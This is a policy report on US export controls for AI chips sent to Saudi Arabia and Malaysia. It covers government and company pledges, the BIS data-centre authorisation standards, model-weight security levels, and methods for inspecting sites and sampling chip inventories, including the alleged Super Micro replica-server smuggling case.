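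Understanding that something is important does not commit a government to doing it, and the phrase "respective policies" lets each signatory keep its existing rules. The declaration names no chips, sites, evidence, inspector, penalty or end date. The wording on supply is slightly firmer, since the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but they do not define a trusted partner. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the initiative had no licensing requirements as of March 2026. A signature is some evidence of a government's political leanings, but it does not show who uses the chips in a particular building.

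### What Humain has promised

Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for US approval to buy chips, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

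Humain's pledge is firmly worded but covers only its own purchases from Huawei. It does not cover equipment from other Chinese makers, or Huawei equipment that a tenant might bring in. It also does not restrict who rents Humain's chips. That gap matters more because only about 1 per cent of the company's AI-processing customers were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. BIS had already warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risked violating the EAR, so the pledge adds most for ordinary equipment such as network switches.

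Whether anyone can enforce Humain's promise depends on where it appears besides the interview, which is only a press statement. If Humain's supplier repeated the promise in a licence application and it was false at the time, the licence would be void. If BIS made it a licence condition, a later purchase from Huawei would be a violation even if Amin had been sincere in 2025. The public record does not show which of these applies.

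Even less information is public about chip security. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale to Humain of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the approval as conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but lists none of them. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which may mean the details were not yet settled. Humain's first Nvidia chips had arrived by the end of December, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025).

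The two governments also signed a memorandum on AI that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as giving the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but doesn't identify who will protect the technology or how. Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details to offer. The two countries' top diplomats signed a separate AI partnership whose joint statement aims to "deepen shared security commitments", according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025). Neither phrase is specific enough to help decide whether a particular customer may use a particular cluster.

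### Malaysia's commitments

After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls". It promised action against parties "found to have contravened any laws". The reference to laws limits the promise, because Malaysian officials can punish only breaches of Malaysian law. Earlier in November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had ruled out investigating Speedmatrix. He said that if companies buy GPUs for their own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

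Malaysia's firmest commitment is its rule, in force since July 2025, that anyone moving high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it needs a permit. Customs officers can enforce this at the border, which makes it a real obstacle to diversion. But Malaysia does not require a licence to import the chips, and data centres do not have to reveal their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to the Straits Times report on chip smuggling. The permit rule does not affect that business as long as the chips stay in Malaysia.

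The government has also said its investment agency will advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. An operator that ignores this advice may break American rules, but the advice itself carries no Malaysian penalty.

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced a plan to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Johari also wants to know where each site is and which operators and large cloud companies are behind it. Reports differ on how firm the plan was. The Vanguard USA described a requirement that Malaysia would put into law, while another report described a law that Malaysia was considering. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

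That is probably too late for the first US deadline. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a US licence. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that in late November Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. The ministry plans to collect these details under the new requirements, which will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls.

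The import figures could help inspectors detect diversion. They could subtract the chips that left under permit from those imported, then compare the result with a count of the chips still in Malaysia. However, Johari did not say whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether officials will visit. Electricity use is a poor substitute for a count. Tom's Hardware, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. Consumption varies with model and workload, so a large hall of idle chips may draw as much power as a small hall of busy ones.

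Neither figure identifies the user. A site could report every chip and every kilowatt-hour accurately while a Chinese company used all of its computing power. Disclosing customers would address this, but Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, notes that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Operators that only rent out space may not know who the final users are.

If Malaysia fails to keep its promises, the penalty will come from Washington. When BIS reviews licences for chips going to Malaysia, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has statutory authority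 for every part of the November rule, mainly its control of remote access. BIS's power to license chip shipments to Malaysia looks much more secure.

### Why a promise may be believed

A buyer may keep a promise that no court could enforce if breaking it would leave the buyer worse off. Economists call such a promise a credible commitment.

One sign that a pledge is sincere is that it was expensive to make. A buyer that installs access logs and pays outside auditors before it receives any chips has spent money that it may recover only if the shipments come. The expense is evidence of sincerity only if a dishonest buyer would have refused to pay it. Humain may lose a cheaper supplier and some goodwill in Beijing by avoiding Huawei, but a company that planned to rent Nvidia chips to barred Chinese customers could avoid Huawei just as easily. Amin's promise is therefore reasonable evidence about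 Humain's suppliers but poor evidence about its customers.

It also helps if the promiser has assets that a penalty can reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the largest shipments go to joint ventures between American companies or to subsidiaries of the big American firms, so that a US company would be "ultimately on the hook". A small reseller with rented servers has little to seize. Humain is somewhere in between. It has American interests to protect, since it said it led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian start-up, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. But its owner is the investment fund of a friendly state, so any large penalty would become a diplomatic matter.

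The prospect of future shipments is probably the buyer's strongest incentive to keep its promise. Suppose a buyer that is caught breaking it faces penalties and loses future supply. Considering only these gains and losses, the buyer is better off keeping the promise if that loss, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is greater than the gain from a breach. If the chance is one in four, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators detect, the loss must be more than four times the gain. Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years when it had approval for 35,000, so more than nine-tenths of its planned supply still depended on Washington.

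Malaysia has a similar incentive. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. But its incentives are more mixed, because China is also a major investor and Chinese companies are important customers.

A buyer may keep its promise only until it has enough chips, because each delivery reduces the future supply it could lose by breaking the promise. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) expects the Gulf states always to be "hedging their bets" between Washington and Beijing, so a buyer there may want to keep the option of serving both.

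Two things slow this decline. Chips age quickly, so a buyer that wants to stay competitive must keep buying new ones, and it needs spare parts and technical support in the meantime. A government can also approve chips in instalments and inspect the site before each one. These incentives work best against a breach that continues for months, such as a rental to a barred company, and less well against a single theft of model weights, which might be worth more than years of future supply.

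Washington must also be willing to carry out its threat to stop shipments. In October 2026 Humain announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That customer has good reason to demand proper security there, but it would also suffer if the US government cut Humain off, and would probably lobby against a cutoff.

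### Unpublished licence conditions

The Commerce Department rarely publishes the conditions it attaches to a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, generally requires the department to withhold licences and the information in applications unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Clear public details were also lacking for the October 2025 approvals of American companies' projects in the Emirates, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

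Chip sales to China are more transparent in one respect, because BIS published the promises that an exporter of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips must make to qualify for case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, for example, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. It must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications. Individual applications remain confidential, but the public still knows more about what a seller to a Shanghai data centre must certify than about what Humain has promised.

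The best argument for publishing licence conditions is that people outside government often discover breaches. A journalist who finds a Chinese company using a cluster in Riyadh needs to know the terms to tell whether this breaks a promise. A sub-tenant not named in the licence may never receive the conditions and could breach them unknowingly. Publication would also let legislators and competing buyers see whether BIS treats similar companies alike, and would make it harder for officials to relax a condition quietly.

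Some secrecy is justified. An application may contain prices, delivery schedules and customers' names that a competitor could use, and a detailed description of guards, cameras and network monitoring would help a thief. Officials may also get stricter terms in private, because a foreign government might quietly accept terms it would refuse in public. And if every buyer could read every licence, each would ask for the mildest conditions BIS had granted anyone else.

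Most of these reasons justify withholding particular details rather than entire conditions. BIS could publish the type of each duty, how long it lasts, who may inspect and what happens after a breach, while keeping floor plans and customer names confidential. It has done something similar for certain exports of high-performance computers, where it requires a security plan signed by the end user and has pointed applicants to a public sample. The bargaining problem would remain, but published minimum terms might reduce it by giving every buyer the same starting point.

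A prospective customer, lender or insurer can ask the operator to show it the conditions under a confidentiality agreement. The statute restricts disclosure by the government, not by the company, so an operator that refuses should be able to point to a specific condition or contract that forbids it. An assessor who has not seen a condition should record it as "not stated", even if a press release describes it as rigorous.

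## Assessing whether a facility is ready before chips arrive

An assessor who cannot see a licence's conditions may still be able to examine the facility. A facility is ready if its controls, staff, records and monitoring are working before restricted chips arrive. Operators offer this readiness as evidence that they can keep their pledges, as G42 does with its "Regulated Technology Environment". For about two years, the EAR also contained a programme for approving data centres largely on the basis of their readiness.

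### Why regulators look at the site first

Officials have the most influence over an operator before they release the chips. If they find that the operator cannot account for visitors to the site, they can hold the shipment until it can. Once the chips are installed, officials can threaten penalties or refuse the next order, but they will probably not get the hardware back.

Inspectors can also test a site's security, but not a chief executive's intentions. For example, they can present an expired pass at the door and see whether it opens.

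Approving a site once saves work as well. A large data centre may receive chips in dozens of shipments from several suppliers, and each shipment may need its own licence. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS argued that its data-centre programme would reduce this work by replacing multiple individual licences with one general authorisation. The operator can then plan construction around a dependable supply, and BIS can ask for more evidence than it could reasonably demand for one small shipment.

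But an operator's readiness is weak evidence of what it will choose to do. An access system that keeps out thieves will still admit anyone the operator approves. The Chinese engineers who used rented servers in Malaysia were paying customers, so better guards would not have stopped them.

An assessment also describes a facility only as it was on one date. A hall with 2,000 chips in January may have 20,000 by December and the same number of guards. Technicians leave, tenants sublet, and a software update may switch off a log without anyone noticing. Most of the evidence also comes from the operator, which writes the policies, pays the consultants and often chooses the day of the visit.

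### The Data Center Validated End User programme

Under the original Validated End User (VEU) scheme, BIS vetted companies in China and India, and exporters could then send them specified items without a separate licence for each sale. In October 2024 BIS added a version for data centres in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. It expected about ten applications, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). One approval could cover nearly everything on the US control list that a data centre needs, including chips, network equipment and software, but not military, missile-related or crime-control items.

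The application was long. BIS asked for:

- current and potential customers, and any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists
- physical and network security at each location, and the rules on which employees could enter or log in
- plans for cybersecurity, monitoring, staff security and reporting incidents
- the design of the network and the companies that provide it
- a way of keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain
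- training in export controls

BIS let an operator withhold its customers' names only if the law forbade disclosure or the circumstances were exceptional, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement might not have been enough. It also wanted a technology control plan showing how much computing power each use required. An assessor can check those figures against the order. If the named customers need 3,000 chips and the operator wants 10,000, the operator should explain who will use the other 7,000.

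A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decided each case. They considered the applicant's export-control record, its links with American and foreign companies, and whether it would accept on-site reviews by US officials. They could also visit the site before approving an application. The operator's national government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and used securely. If an application was refused, exporters could still apply for ordinary licences.

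Successful applicants would receive a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. BIS said it would fit the conditions to the risk, with examples such as excluding anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List and capping the computing power supplied to countries of concern. Before the first shipment, the exporter also had to get the operator to certify in writing how it would use the items.

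The operator then had to report to BIS twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January. Each report had to cover the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the site was using its computing power, and its current customers. BIS could inspect the underlying records on site.

Those reports would have left a gap, because a customer that arrived on 2 January might not appear in one until mid-July. The rule required reports on current customers, so if that customer left in May, it might not appear at all, although the rule also required each report to cover the whole six months.

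The programme dealt better with changes at the site. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, statements in an application counted as continuing representations, so an operator had to report any material change promptly, even while BIS was still reviewing the application. Within a country, the operator could move chips only between its own approved buildings. BIS could suspend or revoke the authorisation at any time.

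### The stricter standards of January 2025

The October 2024 rule required applicants to describe their security but set few measurable standards. The AI Diffusion Rule added more three months later. It also divided approved operators into two types, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains. Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, while companies from elsewhere could obtain one for specified locations.

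The detailed requirements are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which was still in the published regulations in August 2026. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed a way to detect tampering with hardware and software, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

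For computer security, BIS relied largely on FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that the site complied. This attestation is better evidence than the operator's own policy, although the operator would normally pay the assessor.

The staff rules were based on employment history instead of nationality. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services, or for a company on the Entity List, could enter the site unescorted. People who had worked for any other company headquartered in China needed extra vetting. Applied literally, the rules would bar a Malaysian network engineer who once spent a year at Huawei from entering unescorted, but not a Chinese citizen who had worked only for American firms. This is a sensible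 way to address divided loyalties, but it may be expensive where many of the qualified engineers have worked for Huawei.

BIS also examined ownership and suppliers. Operators had to disclose Chinese shareholdings and debts, with a small exception for some listed companies. They also had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese-headquartered makers. They had to record who held the chips throughout each shipment and report any loss or theft within 30 days. Twice a year they had to account for every advanced chip, including those that had failed, moved or been resold, and they had to dispose of old chips in a verifiable way.

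The most technical requirement was that operators work out how fast data could leave through each interface that gave direct or indirect access to model weights, then limit and monitor that rate. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to limit access to a narrow, well-defined channel for purposes such as asking the model questions.

This was a strict requirement, because a terabyte of weights could leak out in six months through any connection that carries more than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than a typical video call. A chatbot that sends each user 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes each, would reach that rate with about 320 simultaneous users. A rate limit alone therefore cannot protect the weights behind a busy service, and the operator also has to control what kind of data the interface can send.

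### Whether BIS approved any site, and what it rescinded

No data centre is publicly known to have obtained the authorisation. BIS published the names of approved companies, but those it listed with the October 2024 rule, such as the Chinese subsidiaries of AMD and Applied Materials, had the older kind of approval.

The stricter standards had even less chance to take effect. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. No site is known to have passed, so an operator that advertises a data centre as built to the VEU standard is relying on its own assessment.

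The status of the data-centre programme since November 2026 is not obvious. Holland & Knight list the Data Center VEU authorisation among the provisions BIS removed, together with two licence exceptions that the Diffusion Rule had created. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), however, describes the rescission as covering the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, and the programme came from a separate rule three months earlier. Undoing only the January 2025 changes would have restored the October 2024 version.

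Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The data-centre programme has probably ended in both its forms, but an exporter whose shipment depends on this should check the current text of § 748.15.

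BIS still approves some buyers in advance, but it now looks more at the company than at the building. It keeps a list of approved entities for the United Arab Emirates. Commercial applicants use the same advisory-opinion procedure as applicants to the VEU programme did, and BIS considers their compliance capabilities and track record, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. In Malaysia and the four other countries that the November rule singles out for their diversion risk, chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the new country-based licence requirement if the exporter meets the reporting rules. A Malaysian company with an excellent site would therefore need a licence when an American company renting a badly guarded hall might not.

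A particular licence can also require a facility to be ready, just as the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to carry out customer checks. That policy does not set a full security standard for the building, so Supplement No. 10 is still useful as a list of questions, even though operators no longer have to follow it.

### Turning the checklist into an assessment

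Because an assessor has limited time, it makes sense to start with the faults that are hardest to repair. Ownership and the host government come first, since an operator cannot easily replace its majority shareholder. The people and the building come next, as some faults there are easier to repair; an operator can install a better fence in a month, for example. Live tests come last, once the basic systems are running.

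| Control, in order | Only paper | Working evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership and debt | The operator's own chart | Company registers and loan agreements that agree with the chart |
| 2. Host government | A minister's speech | A signed assurance that covers the site, and a named official who answers US enquiries |
| 3. Staff | A vetting policy | A file on an applicant whom the operator rejected; a log showing that leavers lost access the same day |
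| 4. Building | A plan marked with guards and cameras | A refused entry in the log; a timed response to an unannounced alarm |
| 5. Deliveries and stock | A shipment security plan | A trial delivery of ordinary servers that staff matched to their serial numbers |
| 6. Network and weights | A network diagram or a certificate | An alert and a blocked transfer when a tester tries to copy out a large dummy file |
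| 7. Customers | A know-your-customer policy | A customer whom staff turned away; usage records that agree with the invoices |
| 8. Incidents | A response plan | A drill with recorded times, a list of faults and proof that someone fixed them |

A refused entry is good evidence that a site's entry controls work. Most logs show only that authorised people came in, which would also happen if the guards admitted everyone. If a log has no refusals, the assessor can test the guards by sending a colleague with an expired pass, after agreeing the test with a senior manager who does not tell the guards. An alarm test should take place at night or on a public holiday, when fewer people are on duty. Under the old BIS standard, a site that relied on its perimeter alarm had to respond within 15 minutes, and the assessor can time the response to check this.

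A facility may promise to vet everyone but check only its employees, and not the cleaners, electricians or server builder's technicians, some of whom spend more time beside the racks than the managers do. The assessor can choose ten names from last month's entry log and ask for each person's vetting record. A sample from the personnel department would leave out anyone that department does not know about.

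A certificate is stronger evidence than the operator's own documents but weaker than seeing the controls work. An outside auditor has examined something, but perhaps not the part that matters. The certificate may cover the cloud software but not the building, or an older hall but not the one that will house the new chips. The address, date and scope usually appear near the front, so an assessor can check them in a few minutes. The auditor's list of exceptions is often more useful than the certificate because it identifies failed controls that the assessor can follow up.

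A new site without chips or customers cannot have a year of logs. BIS accepted either a track record or a "credible plan" on several points, including physical and staff security. An assessor should distinguish between the two. The operator's older data centres can provide a track record if the same managers and systems will run the new one. At the new building, the operator can rehearse by receiving and installing unrestricted servers, renting them to a test customer and then cutting off that customer's access. This costs little compared with a hall of advanced chips, and it reveals mundane problems, such as a loading dock that no camera covers or an alert that goes to a former employee.

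A rehearsal can also test coordination between companies, such as a site operator that controls the doors and a separate cloud provider that controls the accounts. Each may have a good plan for its own part but no agreed telephone number for reaching the other. If the drill begins with a suspicious customer, the cloud provider has to spot the customer, stop the work and preserve the records, and the site operator may have to keep the customer's engineers out.

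It is better to mark each of the eight controls as working, written down only or missing, and to name the gaps that should delay delivery. An average score would be misleading because a site could have seven controls working but no reliable record of who uses its computing power, which would leave it unable to detect what may be the most likely leak. If officials approve the chips in instalments, a small first delivery limits the loss from a mistaken assessment and provides logs that an empty building lacks.

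### Which attackers the site can stop

A facility's security has to be judged against a particular kind of attacker, because a site that can stop a burglar may still be unable to stop an intelligence service. The usual scale comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

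| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
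| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, and each comes with suggested measures. Early steps include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and paying outsiders to attempt a theft. Higher levels add much tighter physical isolation and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running. The RAND team concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take new research and help from national-security agencies.

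AI developers later adopted parts of the scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends a RAND level for each of several dangerous capabilities a model might acquire. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights, much like the limits BIS had proposed. Anthropic did not design its measures to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as a state programme aimed specifically at the company. The SL5 Task Force has been working on what a data centre would need to reach the highest level.

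An assessor should be careful in applying these levels to a chip pledge. RAND was studying the theft of weights from an owner that wants to keep them, and its levels assume an honest operator. They give no assurance against an operator that sells its own servers or rents them to a barred customer, so a site could in principle reach SL4 and still leak computing power through a rental contract. A data centre that runs only models whose weights anyone can download has no secret weights to lose, but smugglers may still want its chips.

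There is no official conversion between the RAND levels and other standards. FedRAMP High, for example, was written for government data in the cloud, and meeting it does not show that a site has reached a particular RAND level. An operator that claims to be at SL3 or SL4 should be able to say who tested the claim, how many testers there were and how long they had. A two-week test by three consultants cannot reproduce a year's work by a hundred people, but it may reveal a fault that either group would have found.

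### Gladstone AI's study of American data centres

The most pessimistic public assessment is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. It concluded that American AI data centres were vulnerable to both theft and sabotage by a capable state. The study drew on conversations with data-centre operators and security officials, and on a visit to a large technology company's data centre with former special-forces personnel. The visitors examined the site as attackers would.

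The study described a case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. It also estimated that an attack costing about $20,000, using a method it withheld, could disable a $2 billion facility for six months or more. It warned that owners may be unable to upgrade some existing buildings to the necessary standard, which is an argument for assessing security at the design stage, well before anyone orders chips.

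Components were a further concern because data centres depend on Chinese factories for many parts of their power, cooling and control systems. A part may arrive with a hidden weakness. In a crisis, China could also delay replacements, which would turn a small act of sabotage into a long shutdown. Supplement No. 10 dealt with only some of these risks. BIS wanted operators to stop depending on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, and on communications and surveillance products that American regulators had listed as security risks. A transformer or a cooling pump would generally have fallen outside those categories.

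Sabotage can make a technology leak easier, even though nobody obtains technology through the sabotage itself. Emergency repairs bring unfamiliar technicians and hurried deliveries into the building when its cameras and alarms may be down. An assessor can ask where critical spare parts come from, how many the site keeps, and who escorts the people who install them.

The study deserves some weight because experienced attackers notice things that auditors miss. There are good reasons not to publish the details, but without them outsiders cannot check the $20,000 estimate or judge how typical the visited site was. Gladstone was also arguing for a much more secure national AI project, so it had reason to emphasise the dangers. Its evidence was about American facilities in early 2025 and does not establish whether a new site in Riyadh or Johor is better or worse, although many such sites buy similar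 equipment.

### How much security is enough

Those who think ordinary commercial security is sufficient can point to the recorded cases. Most of the chips known to have reached China went through resellers and false paperwork, and Chinese companies rented computing power. Nobody had to get past a guard or break encryption. Large cloud companies already protect banks and hospitals, and they would lose a lot of business after a serious theft. Military-grade protection at every site would raise costs, delay construction, and might push some buyers towards Chinese suppliers whose security the US government could not influence.

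The opposing view is that no current site could stop a determined state. RAND's conclusion about SL5, Gladstone's findings, and Anthropic's decision to leave the most capable state attackers out of its 2025 design all support this view. The small number of known thefts is weak reassurance, because a competent intelligence service would leave few traces and the victim might not disclose what it found. The attacker may also be the host government, which can order a company to let it in and send police whom fences and guards could not keep out for long. BIS required a plan against seizure of the chips, but such a plan depends mainly on the host government's good faith, which is one reason BIS also wanted assurances between governments.

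The sceptics are probably right about a top-priority attack on weights, but not every chip needs protection against one. Good commercial security, honest records and customer checks would deal with most of the diversion and rental methods seen so far. Spending another $50 million on the perimeter would do less than finding out who owns the tenants. Commercial security is not enough for the weights of a leading unreleased model, which are safest kept out of any site that has not withstood a serious test by skilled attackers.

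Imperfect protection of weights is still useful if it delays theft, because a model's lead does not last. If the Institute for Progress is right that Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind, a theft that takes a year may give them a model they could have built themselves by then. BIS's six-month extraction threshold fits that reasoning, though BIS may have chosen it for other reasons. The benefit of delay disappears if an undetected intruder copies each new model as it arrives, so detecting intruders quickly may matter as much as keeping them out.

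A useful readiness assessment states what a facility can protect, against which attackers, and as of what date. An assessor might find that on 1 December a hall was ready to run publicly released models for named customers, had withstood a test by a small professional team, and had not been tested against an attack by a state. A lender or licensing officer could then, for example, approve 5,000 chips for those customers and require a new assessment before the developer sends an unreleased model to the facility.

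## Inspecting the site and counting the chips

After an operator receives 5,000 approved chips, an inspector has to check whether it still has them by comparing the chips in the building with export records. This comparison can mislead because the records may be incomplete and smugglers can fill a rack with look-alike machines. Finding out who uses the chips takes separate checks on customers.

### From the export file to the server hall

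Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that BIS officers or private auditors could follow. The inspector starts with the paperwork, comparing the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement to find any company, quantity or destination that the authorisation does not cover. The inspector then uses carriers' tracking data, air waybills and the warehouse's receiving log to check whether the goods went where the exporter declared.

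The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation, describes a customs record for a shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The record listed $11 million of "storage chassis", the housings of data-storage machines. However, the product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108. That is far too much for a chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units. The mismatch would have justified opening a box, though it does not prove what was inside.

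Smugglers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, so document checks alone mostly catch the careless ones. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate these checks as low in effectiveness and suggest tracing only a random sample of chips.

The inspector also needs a list of what should be on site now. Export filings give the total shipped, but breakdowns, sales and transfers change the stock afterwards. The EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, so a licence condition or a contract must require them. Before the visit, the operator sends its inventory by serial number, a map of the racks, its delivery logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort the inspector. Even without a reliable list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

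At the site, the inspector picks machines at random from the list, finds each one and reads its serial number. A match doesn't prove that the machine is the one listed, because the label and the screen can both show the same false number. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia* relays claims from December 2024 that some buyers had copied serial numbers onto other equipment, and that smugglers had sometimes altered the number shown by a server's operating system.

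Inspectors should next confirm that the machine works. The strongest test is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and then confirming with attestation. Inspectors should run the test from their own computer, because the operator's could display a false result. A chip still in its box has to be installed in a working server before it can be tested.

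A chip may be missing for an innocent reason, such as being away for repair. In that case, the operator should have a shipping record and the repairer should be able to confirm that it has the chip. The inspector photographs the equipment with the time and location embedded in the image, saves copies of the matching inventory records, and writes a report listing the serial numbers verified, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up. The report should also list anything the inspector asked to see but could not.

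### How many machines to check

Nobody can open every server in a large hall, so inspectors work from a sample. Suppose that a share p of the chips on the list is missing. A random check then finds its chip in place with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all find their chips in place with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

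If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, an inspector who makes 59 checks has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing.

The size of the site hardly affects these figures unless the site is small. At a site with 200 chips and ten missing, 51 checks are enough, because each chip found in place leaves fewer that could be missing. But a loss of 5 per cent is 250 chips at a site with 5,000 and 2,500 at a site with 50,000, so the inspector should first decide how many missing chips would matter. Detecting the loss of one eight-chip server from a hall of 20,000 chips would take more than 6,000 random checks, and in that case an automated inventory of every chip makes more sense.

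The formula works only if the inspector chooses chips at random across the whole site, so it does not apply if the operator chooses the aisle. Thieves usually take whole servers, so reading all 64 chips in eight servers amounts to about eight checks. With 5 per cent of servers missing, that gives a 34 per cent chance of finding a gap, compared with 96 per cent for 64 chips chosen at random across the site.

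Substitutes weaken an inspection more than a small sample does. Suppose 5 per cent of the chips are missing, but 90 per cent of those have been replaced with substitutes that pass the check. Only 0.5 per cent of the list would then show up as missing, and 59 checks would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip. The inspector could restore the chance to 95 per cent by making 598 checks, or could use a better test. A test that exposed half of the substitutes would raise the detectable share to 2.75 per cent, and the original 59 checks would then succeed about 81 per cent of the time. If every missing chip had a substitute that always passed, increasing the number of checks would not help.

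An inspector who finds no problems in 59 checks can report only that a loss of 5 per cent or more of the chips would very probably have shown up, provided that the test recognises fakes. Smaller losses are still quite possible.

### The replicas in the Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. All three were connected with the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, as described in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), they ordered servers through a company in Southeast Asia, which supplied false documents, and had them repacked in unmarked boxes. When the manufacturer's auditors checked the buyer's stock, the defendants allegedly put non-working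 replicas in place of the real servers.

A government inspector was allegedly deceived in the same way. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports the allegation that Sun helped set up replicas in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer, who was inspecting servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

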